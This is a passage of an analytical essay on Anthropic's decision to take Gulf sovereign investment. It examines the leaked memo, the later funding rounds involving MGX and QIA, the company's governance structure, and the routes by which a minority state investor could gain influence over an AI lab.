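If Lab B refuses the money, Lab A gets 4 by taking it and 3 by refusing. If B takes it, A gets 2 by taking it and 1 by refusing. A therefore does better by taking the money whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both take it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get under a ban. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Either lab could sincerely lobby for a ban and still take the money without one, so Amodei was right that doing both is not hypocritical in itself.

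But Lab A in this example would have taken the money even if Lab B had refused. Amodei described a more reluctant company, which acts only because others have. To represent that, suppose the first lab to take Gulf money attracts so much criticism that it gets 2.5 points instead of 4. Each lab would then prefer to do whatever the other does. They may not need a law, since a pledge they trusted could be enough to keep both from taking the money. The excerpts contain no mention of Anthropic proposing such a pledge to its rivals.

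### What the payoff table leaves out

The numbers in the table measure only how well each lab does, and leave out the people who live under the rulers being enriched. Suppose each lab that takes the money does 2 points of harm to those people. If Lab B has already taken it, Lab A gains 1 point by joining in, from 1 to 2, and adds another 2 points of harm, the same amount it would have added if B had refused. The failure of the ban therefore changes how much Lab A loses by refusing the money, but does not make its contribution to a dictator's wealth any less bad.

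The best reply is that a fund turned away by one lab will invest somewhere else. If it would have earned three-quarters as much from other shares, Lab A's sale adds only 0.5 points of harm, less than Lab A's gain of 1 point. This probably applied to some extent to Anthropic, since Gulf funds could invest in other AI companies. The reply is weaker when an investment does far better than the alternatives, as companies tell their investors to expect.

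The table also leaves out the possibility that a future Congress could bring back the ban. Each lab that takes Gulf money makes this less likely, because one more company would lose by a ban and one fewer could credibly argue for it. Suppose Lab B has already taken the money, and a later ban would undo the deals and give both labs 3 points. If the ban has a 20% chance when Lab A holds out and a 10% chance when it joins, Lab A expects 1.4 points from refusing and 2.1 from taking the money. Joining now gains it 0.7 points instead of 1, but it still joins. Even if joining removed any chance of a ban, Lab A would do better by holding out only if that gave the ban more than a 50% chance.

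A company looking after its own position would therefore give this effect little weight, but one that claims to act for humanity should give it more, because most of the benefit of a ban goes to other people. Amodei listed the erosion of standards among the downsides. His account of the race to the top makes the problem more serious, because if Anthropic's scaling policy made it easier for people at other labs to argue for one, taking Gulf investment would make it easier for them to argue for that too.

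OpenAI soon cited Anthropic's example to defend its own decisions more generally. In Kantrowitz's profile, published that summer, Amodei sharply questioned the sincerity of his former employer's leaders. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard in the industry, "including at Anthropic". The spokesperson did not mention the Gulf, but Amodei's recent decision to seek Gulf money made the reply harder for Anthropic to answer.

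Another problem with applying the argument to Anthropic is that the company had publicly asked for restrictions on chips, model weights and data centres abroad, but never for a ban on Gulf shareholders. It lost the debate about data centres and then sold shares, which is a different activity from the ones it had wanted restricted.

Amodei argued both that the ban had failed and that selling shares to Gulf states was different and mostly harmless. He needed the first argument only if share sales were among the things that everyone should have been stopped from doing, because Anthropic would then be joining in something it opposed. His phrase about making up the disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable" suggests that he saw a difference of degree, with share sales somewhat objectionable and training clusters much more so. Ellen rejected that kind of reasoning, saying "‘Less reckless’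 is still reckless", when he compared Anthropic's model releases with OpenAI's.

### "No bad person should ever benefit"

The most widely quoted line in the memo concerns the people who would profit. Amodei called enriching them "a real downside" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

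Amodei was right, because no company could follow the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. Anthropic sells subscriptions to people whose character it cannot judge, and bad people may own the companies that buy its models. Abu Dhabi had also been a shareholder since ATIC bought Anthropic shares from FTX in 2024. If ATIC still held them in July 2025, the emirate's rulers would benefit from Anthropic's success whatever Amodei decided.

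But few critics would need to defend such an extreme version of the objection. A more moderate critic could say that Anthropic should not choose to sell a large stake to a fund controlled by rulers who imprison their opponents, at least while it can raise enough money elsewhere. That principle concerns deliberate sales to such governments, not every bad person who might benefit incidentally. Plenty of businesses turn down particular investors and stay in business.

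To answer the moderate version, Amodei would have had to show that other investors could not supply the money, or that they would have wanted something worse in return. Pointing out that business is difficult was not enough. His claim that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the money is a start. Kantrowitz added a little support when he wrote that Anthropic was running out of places to get bigger cheques.

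Amodei was writing to his own staff, and some of them may have held the absolute principle, in which case he was answering a real objection. He was also open about the downside, using the word "dictators" for people he was about to ask for money, when most chief executives would have chosen a softer term such as "strategic partners." The line is still a poor summary of the dispute, because it implies that the critics wanted a company with no connection to anyone bad.

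### Hypocrisy and the reaction to the leak

In the memo, Amodei predicted a "comms headache". He wrote that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid", and so understood substantive issues poorly.

Tangermann wrote that Amodei could not let his conscience win and described the decision as a major reversal. Kurko called it an about-face but was more sympathetic, and thought the dilemma might be unavoidable. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) described it in his newsletter as a race for capital, in which Amodei had to keep up if others were willing to take the money. That comes close to a defence and is much the same argument as Amodei's own. Transformer, which covers AI policy, gave the memo one neutral sentence among the week's industry news.

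Some of these writers overstated the change. Evans wrote that Amodei had previously ruled out money from Gulf monarchies on human rights grounds, but CNBC's sources had described a refusal of Saudi money on national security grounds. Kurko described the FTX sale as if Anthropic had owned part of FTX, when FTX had owned part of Anthropic.

Amodei let the need for money outweigh his reluctance to enrich authoritarian rulers, but in the same message he restated Anthropic's opposition to building large training clusters in the Gulf. The common summary, that the need for funding overrode Anthropic's principles, is therefore half right. Whether he overrode a principle at all depends on whether that reluctance had ever been one. A company keeps to a principle even when doing so is expensive, and Amodei treated the enrichment of dictators as a harm to weigh against other things.

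His claim to consistency was also partly a prediction. Selling a stake to Abu Dhabi or Qatar is compatible with democracies setting the terms for AI only as long as the new shareholders don't affect where Anthropic trains its models or what it says about export controls. Nobody could know in July 2025 whether they would, which is one reason the accusation of hypocrisy, though understandable, was premature.

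Ellen argued, more originally, that Anthropic worried about authoritarianism abroad while ignoring the danger of it in the United States. In November 2024, Anthropic had agreed to work with Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company that Ellen calls a mass surveillance contractor, to supply its models to American intelligence and defence agencies. In 2025 it launched versions of Claude for national security customers and won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Ellen suspected that Anthropic campaigned about risks it could raise with little harm to itself and kept quiet about those that would upset its partners, though he wrote that he was not very confident of this explanation.

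His criticism does not show whether Gulf money was acceptable. Americans can vote out their government and Emiratis cannot, so Amodei had grounds for treating the two differently. But the supply chain argument depends on someone deciding which governments are too authoritarian to be trusted with AI, and Anthropic was deciding this about governments that were its customers or that it hoped would become its shareholders.

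## What Anthropic did after the memo

Anthropic first took money directly from a Gulf state fund about six weeks after Amodei's memo. By November 2026, Qatar's QIA had invested in three of its funding rounds and Abu Dhabi's MGX in at least two, and MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. Amodei had told staff that Gulf investors would get a financial return and no concessions. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a private promise to an investor, but they can see which companies supply Anthropic's computing power and what it has written about authoritarian governments since it began taking their money.

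### The Gulf funds in each round

| Date | Amount raised | Anthropic's valuation | QIA's part | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed | Not named |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed | Co-lead, reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed | Investor, amount undisclosed |
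| November 2026 (IPO) | $81.3 billion | About $1.7 trillion | Not known | Reported buyer, amount undisclosed |

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) was the first Gulf fund to invest after the memo. In September 2025, Anthropic listed it as one of 19 "significant investors" in a round led by three American firms. Investors in the round together bought about 7% of the company, but Anthropic gave no figure for QIA.

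Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the American firm Coatue led the February round, and Anthropic (2026) named MGX as one of five co-leads below them. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX planned to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. The round was larger than Bloomberg's sources expected, so MGX may have invested more. But even $900 million would have been 3% of the round and bought less than 0.25% of Anthropic.

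MGX invested again in May, this time not as a co-lead. Anthropic (2026) did not name QIA when it announced the round, but Darasha reported for the business news service Zawya that QIA had taken part and increased its investment.

Both funds hold small stakes compared with Anthropic's technology partners. Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of the company after the IPO (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* reproduces an October 2026 Reuters list of Anthropic's key investors, which includes neither MGX nor QIA.

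### MGX's $20 billion gain

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO and raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time, according to *Anthropic's record IPO gives Abu Dhabi's MGX a $20 billion paper gain*, by the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson used that price to put the fund's unrealised gain at about $20 billion, but did not say how many shares the fund held.

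The gain sets a lower limit on MGX's stake, because the shares must be worth the gain plus whatever the fund paid for them. The stake is therefore worth more than $20 billion, or at least 1.2% of a company worth $1.7 trillion. The American venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed, which backed Anthropic much earlier, hold about $25 billion each (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). This suggests that MGX is probably one of the largest institutional shareholders apart from the founders and strategic partners, as Jiemian also reported.

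MGX's known purchases do not easily explain a gain that large. Anthropic's valuation rose about 4.5-fold between the February round and the first day of trading, so $900 million invested in February would have gained at most about $3 billion. Shares bought in the IPO gained only 17% that day. Investors in the May round gained at most 76%, so MGX would have needed to invest more than $20 billion in that round to make most of the remaining $17 billion. That would have been over 40% of the money in the round that did not come from large cloud companies, which is implausible for a fund that was not a co-lead.

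MGX probably bought much of its stake before the February round, at lower prices. Varghese reported that MGX already held Anthropic shares by then, and that its spokesperson credited investing over several rounds with keeping its average entry price attractive. EnterpriseAM's description of QIA as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February conflicts with Varghese's report and overlooks ATIC, the Mubadala subsidiary that bought Anthropic shares from FTX in 2024.

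Two guesses might explain the gain. Mubadala could have passed ATIC's shares on to MGX. Those shares were worth perhaps $14 billion at the IPO, enough to explain most of the gain. Or MGX could have bought roughly $2 billion of shares at the September 2025 price without appearing among the named investors.

Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. How much Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment did so depends on where MGX got its shares. If most of the $20 billion came from the FTX shares, Abu Dhabi would have made that money even if Anthropic had never sought Gulf investment. If MGX bought its early shares from Anthropic after the memo, the decision was worth many billions of dollars to the emirate within about 14 months.

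The need for capital that Amodei had cited in the memo hardly applied to the IPO. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Gulf News, so other buyers would have taken MGX's portion. But turning MGX away would have achieved little, since it could have bought shares on the exchange the same day.

### The memo's undertakings

In the memo, Amodei set out four limits on Anthropic's dealings with the Gulf. The company's reported refusal of Saudi money in 2024 was separate from these limits.

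| Undertaking | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purely financial stakes | No known board seat or other concession, but a private promise might not show | Not publicly known |
| No data centres in the Gulf | No known site there, and large supply agreements with American companies | Kept |
| Refusing requests for more | No known request or refusal | Not publicly known |
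| Serving the region under the usage policy | Anthropic sells there, with no known figures on enforcement in the region | Not publicly known |
| No Saudi state investment | No Saudi state fund among the named investors | Kept, as far as the lists show |

The promise about data centres is the easiest to check and was the most expensive to keep. Amodei complained in the memo that the typical rival seemed willing to send its largest five-gigawatt training runs to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In its May 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip company Broadcom. It had also rented capacity in Colossus 1 and 2, the clusters SpaceX took over when it merged with xAI. None of this capacity appears to depend on a site in the Gulf.

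Amodei promised only that Anthropic would not build data centres in the region. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and Amazon has data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. If one of these companies ran Claude in the Gulf, Anthropic would have kept its promise, but a copy of the model's weights would be there. The funding announcements do not list where the cloud companies run Claude.

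The SpaceX agreement gives Abu Dhabi a second financial interest in Anthropic. MGX owns shares in SpaceX, and its directors noted in October that SpaceX was earning more from leasing out computing capacity, according to Varghese. MGX therefore profits slightly when Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, as well as when Anthropic's shares rise. This is not a concession to MGX, which has no obvious way to use its small stake in SpaceX as leverage. But it makes "purely financial" a less precise description than it was in July 2025.

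The promise to "hold firm" is almost impossible to verify from outside. If MGX asked for a data centre and Anthropic declined, neither would have much reason to announce it. If Anthropic had agreed, the public would eventually have learned of the data centre, so the absence of one is some evidence that the company has resisted the largest request it feared. That absence doesn't show whether Anthropic has granted smaller favours, such as early access to a model or a milder position in a policy paper.

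Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word that it follows its own rules when selling services in the Middle East. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes Christopher Nulty, a company spokesperson, as saying that Anthropic served the region commercially "in line with our Usage Policy". Anthropic does not appear to have announced an office in the Gulf or a contract with a Gulf government, whereas OpenAI signed an agreement covering Abu Dhabi's permit system in November 2026. A ministry could still use Claude through a cloud company or a contractor. To judge how well Anthropic enforces its policy, outsiders would need to know how many accounts in the region it had investigated or closed, and why.

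WIRED noted in July 2025 that Anthropic had not said whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed. PIF is not on the investor lists for any of the three later rounds. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that PIF's AI company, HUMAIN, invested in xAI instead. However, the lists are incomplete, since the May list omits QIA, and they do not show whose money the venture funds invested. Anthropic has also lost most of its power to choose its shareholders since the IPO, and PIF can now buy shares on the Nasdaq.

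### What Amodei wrote in January 2026

Amodei returned to the danger of authoritarian AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that appeared when QIA was already a shareholder and MGX was about to co-lead a funding round. The essay ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and "non-democratic countries with large datacenters" third, ahead of AI companies such as his own.

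He considered these countries a lesser danger than China because they had no companies making frontier models and most were less repressive. But he warned that their governments could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI for their own ends. He did not name the UAE, but he noted that companies from democracies had often built these data centres, a description that fits Stargate UAE.

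In a footnote, Amodei accepted that data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies controlled them, and he thought the risk was small unless the sites were very large. He still recommended caution about very large sites where the rule of law was weak. This was a softer position than in the memo, where he recalled that Anthropic had "vociferously pushed" against big data centres in the Middle East.

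Elsewhere in the essay he was harsher than Anthropic's new shareholders might have liked. He raised the possibility that autocracy would become an unacceptable form of government once AI was powerful enough, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He presented this as a stronger version of his own view, without fully committing to it. Still, he would probably have left it out if he had been careful to avoid offending hereditary rulers.

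### The May 2026 policy paper and The Intercept's criticism

Anthropic published its own paper on authoritarian AI, *2028* (2026), on 14 May 2026, two weeks before it announced the $65 billion round. The paper contrasts two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese labs from copying American models and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it fails to act, and Chinese models that are nearly as good spread around the world because they are cheap. The paper discusses the Chinese Communist Party at length but never mentions the UAE, Qatar or the Gulf.

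Biddle criticised this omission in The Intercept on 6 June. He wrote that Anthropic had a double standard on authoritarianism, which suggested that it was as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. He also wrote that the company seldom acknowledged Abu Dhabi's stake in public. That is fair, although Anthropic had named MGX in both of its 2026 funding announcements. It did not mention in either that Abu Dhabi's government backs the fund, so a reader who did not know the name could have taken MGX for another American investment firm.

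Biddle also complained that Anthropic objected only to China using AI in the ways it described, not to the uses themselves. He pointed out that American agencies already used AI for intelligence, military operations and immigration enforcement. This is a reasonable criticism of the May paper, which contains little about abuses by democracies. It is less convincing as a criticism of Anthropic's views in general, because in January Amodei had called for limits on what democratic governments may do with AI and described domestic mass surveillance as a "bright red" line.

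The paper also contains a partial reply to Biddle. Anthropic wrote that it focused on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime was as able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It described China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs working at the frontier. The UAE is not about to overtake American AI companies, so a paper about who will lead in AI could reasonably leave it out.

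Besides its argument about leadership, Anthropic warned that AI could free rulers from the human enforcers they have always depended on. A government without its own frontier lab could do this with access to a good model and enough chips to run it, which Abu Dhabi is acquiring. Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". Whether the UAE counts as powerful is debatable. It is a small country, but its government has money, data centres and a record of spying on its critics.

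A passage about exports has attracted less attention but bears more directly on the Gulf. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep promoting "trusted AI hardware and models" around the world, so that Chinese companies would find fewer customers. It did not repeat its 2025 warnings about scarce chips and authoritarian regimes offering cheap energy. It used Southeast Asia as its example of foreign data centres helping Chinese labs evade export controls. The new position is close to the argument David Sacks had used to defend chip sales to the UAE.

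Amodei himself seemed less enthusiastic about exports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published within days of Biddle's article, he criticized the common instinct to treat AI as a matter of trade policy and spread American technology around the world. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which included rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards for civil liberties.

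The essay does not defend Anthropic's Gulf shareholders. The coalition would offer chips only to countries that changed their behaviour, whereas MGX and QIA, as far as anyone knows, got their shares without their governments changing anything. Amodei could have argued that shared investments would draw the UAE towards the coalition's standards, but this difference would have been an obvious weakness in that argument.

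### Whether Anthropic's silence is evidence of influence

The timing of the May paper on authoritarian AI looks suspicious, because Anthropic left Abu Dhabi out of it while raising money from an Abu Dhabi fund. If the soft power Amodei had predicted was at work, it could have led to this omission without anyone at MGX asking for it.

The paper would probably have looked the same without any Gulf money. Amodei and Pottinger had already concentrated on China in January 2025, before Anthropic sold any shares to a Gulf state. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, attributes the company's position to something like religious faith, in which it doesn't question its beliefs about China and is unwilling to consider contrary evidence. If that is right, Anthropic has a different fault from the one Biddle suspected, and Abu Dhabi did not cause it.

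China was also a timely subject. ThePrint noted that the paper came out while President Trump was visiting Beijing for talks in which technology was a main topic. Anthropic also had domestic reasons for caution, since it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and attacking the administration's year-old Gulf deals would have started another quarrel.

The omission of Abu Dhabi is weak evidence that Gulf investment influenced the paper. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it did. Suppose also that Anthropic would have left Abu Dhabi out with 95% probability if the investment had influenced the paper, and with 80% probability if it had not. The omission should then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 23%.

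The missing warning about cheap energy is somewhat better evidence that the money influenced Anthropic, because Anthropic had given the warning before it took the money and then stopped. But American policy changed in between. In early 2025 the government was still deciding how many chips the Gulf could import, and Anthropic was responding to its requests for comment. By May 2026 that argument was lost. Amodei had also repeated a milder form of the warning in January, after QIA invested, which he would have been less likely to do if the money had made him keep quiet.

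An earlier draft containing a passage on the Gulf that was later removed, or a message from a fund about Anthropic's policy work, would be stronger evidence of investor influence. That explanation would also become much more plausible if, when Abu Dhabi next needs American export licences, Anthropic supported large shipments to the UAE without the security conditions it demanded in 2025.

Anthropic's policy staff may also have left out the UAE from habit or politeness, without giving it much thought, since companies rarely insult their shareholders in public. That would be a weak form of the soft power Amodei described, even if no one had changed their mind about authoritarian governments.

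Biddle's criticism does not depend on which explanation is right. Academic journals ask an economist who writes about drug prices to disclose payments from a drug company, even if the money did not affect the article, so readers can judge for themselves. Anthropic could likewise have added a sentence to its paper saying that state funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar owned some of its shares.

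## What influence a minority state investor can have over a lab

MGX and QIA own too little of OpenAI or Anthropic to win a shareholder vote, and both companies choose their directors in ways that would keep the funds from taking control of the board even if they owned far more. Any influence the funds have must come from contracts or from the labs' wish to stay on good terms with them in the hope of future money. Unlike a contract, that hope may leave no written record.

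### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before its IPO, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
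| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to help keep the company to its public purpose. It elects four of the seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, where the founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

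Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a state fund holding 3% of them would have about 1.5%. If every other Class A holder sided with the fund against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Even if the Class A holders could win, they would fill only three board seats, one short of a majority.

MGX's voting stake is probably close to the assumed 3%. A paper gain of $20 billion at $97.17 a share requires at least 206 million shares. Lichtenberg's figures for Amazon and Google imply that Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares outstanding, including 3.7 billion non-voting shares held by those two companies. MGX would therefore have at least 2% of the voting shares if its shares are Class A.

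The founders' share does not always cancel out the other votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, and the fund's 3% would then count for about 3% of the total. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then choose three directors, but the trust would still choose four.

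A government that wanted to change Anthropic's course would do better to persuade the founders or the trustees than to buy shares. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The trustees appoint their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote in a sympathetic trustee.

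Much of this structure is newer than the Gulf investments. The founders' share dates from the IPO, and the trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026, the month MGX co-led a funding round. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A Gulf fund with voting shares would have had a small say in that decision.

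It is not clear whether the funds had votes at that stage. FTX's shares carried no votes while FTX owned them, but the terms on which ATIC took them over are not public. The prospectus exhibits include an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle larger investors to regular financial reports until a company lists, and seldom give a small holder a say in research. Neither MGX nor QIA has been reported to have a board seat or an observer's seat.

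### Control of OpenAI

A fund with 1% of OpenAI has no more power over the board than a fund with 1% of Anthropic, though OpenAI's arrangement is different. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the company in which investors own shares. At that time, the Foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Later funding rounds have diluted both stakes, but the Foundation's right to choose directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

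MGX and its fellow investors had more leverage before the reorganisation. According to press reports at the time, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to halve its planned $40 billion investment if the change was not complete by the end of that year. OpenAI already wanted to reorganise, but these conditions made failure very expensive while it was negotiating the terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. This is the clearest case of investors using money to affect OpenAI's governance, and MGX took part as one member of a large group led by an American firm.

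An investor can also have a lot of influence without formal power. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote on who led the company. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who would follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft's influence came from its ability to employ the staff and run the models on its own computers, neither of which MGX could easily do.

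### American review of foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which made a Saudi-owned fund sell its stake in the chip startup Rain AI, once reviewed only deals that could give a foreign investor control. In 2018 Congress let it also review some minority investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab probably fits at least one of these categories.

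Whether CFIUS can review a minority stake depends mainly on what the investor gets with the shares. It can review a stake of any size that comes with a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director. It can also review one that gives the investor access to important non-public technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology beyond voting its shares. Financial results do not count as technical information. CFIUS could therefore review a $1 billion purchase of 0.1% of a lab that included a board observer's seat, but generally not a $10 billion purchase of 1% that gave the fund only quarterly accounts.

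A government-owned investor normally has to notify CFIUS before buying at least 25% of the votes in such a company, far more than any Gulf fund has bought in either lab. An investor may also have to notify CFIUS if it would gain one of the rights above and the company's technology needs an export licence for the investor's country. Many other filings are voluntary, but officials can open a review after a deal has closed.

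Anthropic may have given up little by insisting on "purely financial" investment, the condition in Amodei's memo. Under these American rules, a fund that wanted to avoid a long security review already had a reason to accept no board seat and no technical access.

CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders do not know whether it has examined MGX's or QIA's purchases. Its job is to protect American national security, so it would not ordinarily object to a deal on the grounds that the profits go to an authoritarian ruler. It also has no practical way to regulate a lab's hope that a fund will invest again. In February 2025 the Trump administration announced a planned fast track to make reviews easier for investors from allied and partner countries, on the condition that they keep their distance from adversaries such as China.

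### What Google and Amazon can withhold

Anthropic's commercial investors have no votes either, but their contracts give them much more influence than any known right gives the Gulf funds. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus exhibits, that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted.

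*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives a lower figure of $20 billion, taken from the prospectus, for the further financing Anthropic could request until the end of 2030. Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO, leaving $10 billion of that financing. The two accounts may divide Google's commitment differently, but in both, Google can withhold some money if Anthropic's revenue falls short.

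Google's ability to defer funding when Anthropic misses a revenue target could affect safety decisions even if nobody at Google mentions them. Suppose Anthropic wanted to delay a model for three months of further testing, and the delay would make it miss a target. Google could defer the funding, so the delay would cost Anthropic capital as well as sales. According to Zinner, Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets, so the pressure is weak for now, but it would be strongest in a year when revenue was poor.

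Amazon offered up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity, rather than revenue, under the companies' other agreements. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each company can waive its own cap. Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the IPO, so some of the money it has lent Anthropic has not been converted into shares. Converting all of it would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, according to Lichtenberg.

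Anthropic's computing contracts give its suppliers greater leverage. It has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269.4 billion over the next decade or so, by the calculation in Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. It owes the minimum however little it uses, and can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The three companies also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Lichtenberg reported that these sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

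According to public information, Anthropic depends on Google in several ways but on MGX only as a shareholder. OpenAI's relationship with Abu Dhabi is more like Anthropic's with Google. G42 is building a site where OpenAI will run its models and is helping to sell those models, and G42's chairman also chairs a fund that invests in OpenAI. If ownership is combined with such contracts, the small size of a stake is a poor guide to the investor's power.

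### Influence through the hope of more money

The soft power that worried Amodei in his memo comes from what a company expects its investors to do. Suppose a lab expects a fund to put $3 billion into its next round, and thinks that publishing a critical policy paper would raise the chance of the fund dropping out by 10 percentage points. Publishing would then reduce the funding the lab can expect from the fund by $300 million. If other investors would supply the same money at a 5% lower share price, the expected cost to the lab is only about $15 million in extra shares. If nobody else would supply it, the expected loss is the full $300 million. The fund therefore has about twenty times as much influence over a lab with no other willing investors, even if its stake is the same.

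By this reasoning, Anthropic had little to fear from a Gulf fund in late 2026. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the IPO, and Zinner reported that the listing and the private sale raised about $117 billion more after costs. The company can also sell more shares on the open market. OpenAI was more exposed that autumn, when Emirati investors were ready to invest billions of dollars and others were resisting its price.

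If the hope of Gulf money in later rounds affected a lab's conduct, the lab would be expected to soften its public positions on Gulf governments as a round approaches and harden them again after it closes. The change should also be specific to the Gulf. Dropping a planned comment on the UAE while still criticising China and Russia would look more suspicious than growing quieter about every controversial subject before each round, which is probably just caution. A single silence proves little, so this test needs several rounds and a record of what the lab was saying beforehand.

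### Influence through contracts and local computing

A government that buys a lab's services can threaten to buy less. Employees whose targets depend on keeping that customer may also argue its case inside the lab without being asked. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi created such a relationship. Any resulting favours would probably show up in how OpenAI enforces its rules. OpenAI might let a ministry keep its access after conduct for which it would close another customer's account, or grant the ministry an exception to the limits on surveillance.

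The labs' reports on misuse of their models offer one possible way to check whether a state investor gets lenient treatment. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial network had used Claude to run social media accounts for several clients. Some of the accounts promoted the UAE as a better place for business than Europe. Anthropic thought the activity resembled a state-linked campaign but could not confirm who was behind it. It published the report before it had sold any shares directly to a Gulf fund. If outside researchers found a new Emirati operation using Claude or ChatGPT, and the lab's own reports left it out, that would be fairly good evidence of leniency.

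A host government can threaten to interrupt a lab's local computing, and the strength of that threat depends on how much of the lab's capacity is there. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the company's total computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have been about a tenth of that, and OpenAI has been adding capacity elsewhere. Losing a tenth would hurt OpenAI, but the company could survive it. Losing the full gigawatt could matter more, especially if OpenAI had promised it to customers in the region and had no spare machines to serve them.

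Signs of such pressure would include approval of a stalled permit soon after the lab gives in, or OpenAI lobbying Washington for arms sales to the UAE. Lobbying for more chip exports to Abu Dhabi would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI wants to use those chips itself.

### Self-censorship

A state investor can put a technology company in an awkward position, as happened at Uber. Saudi Arabia's PIF invested $3.5 billion in Uber in 2016, and its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board. In a television interview in November 2019, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the murder of Jamal Khashoggi a mistake and compared it with a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He retracted the remark within a day and called the murder reprehensible.

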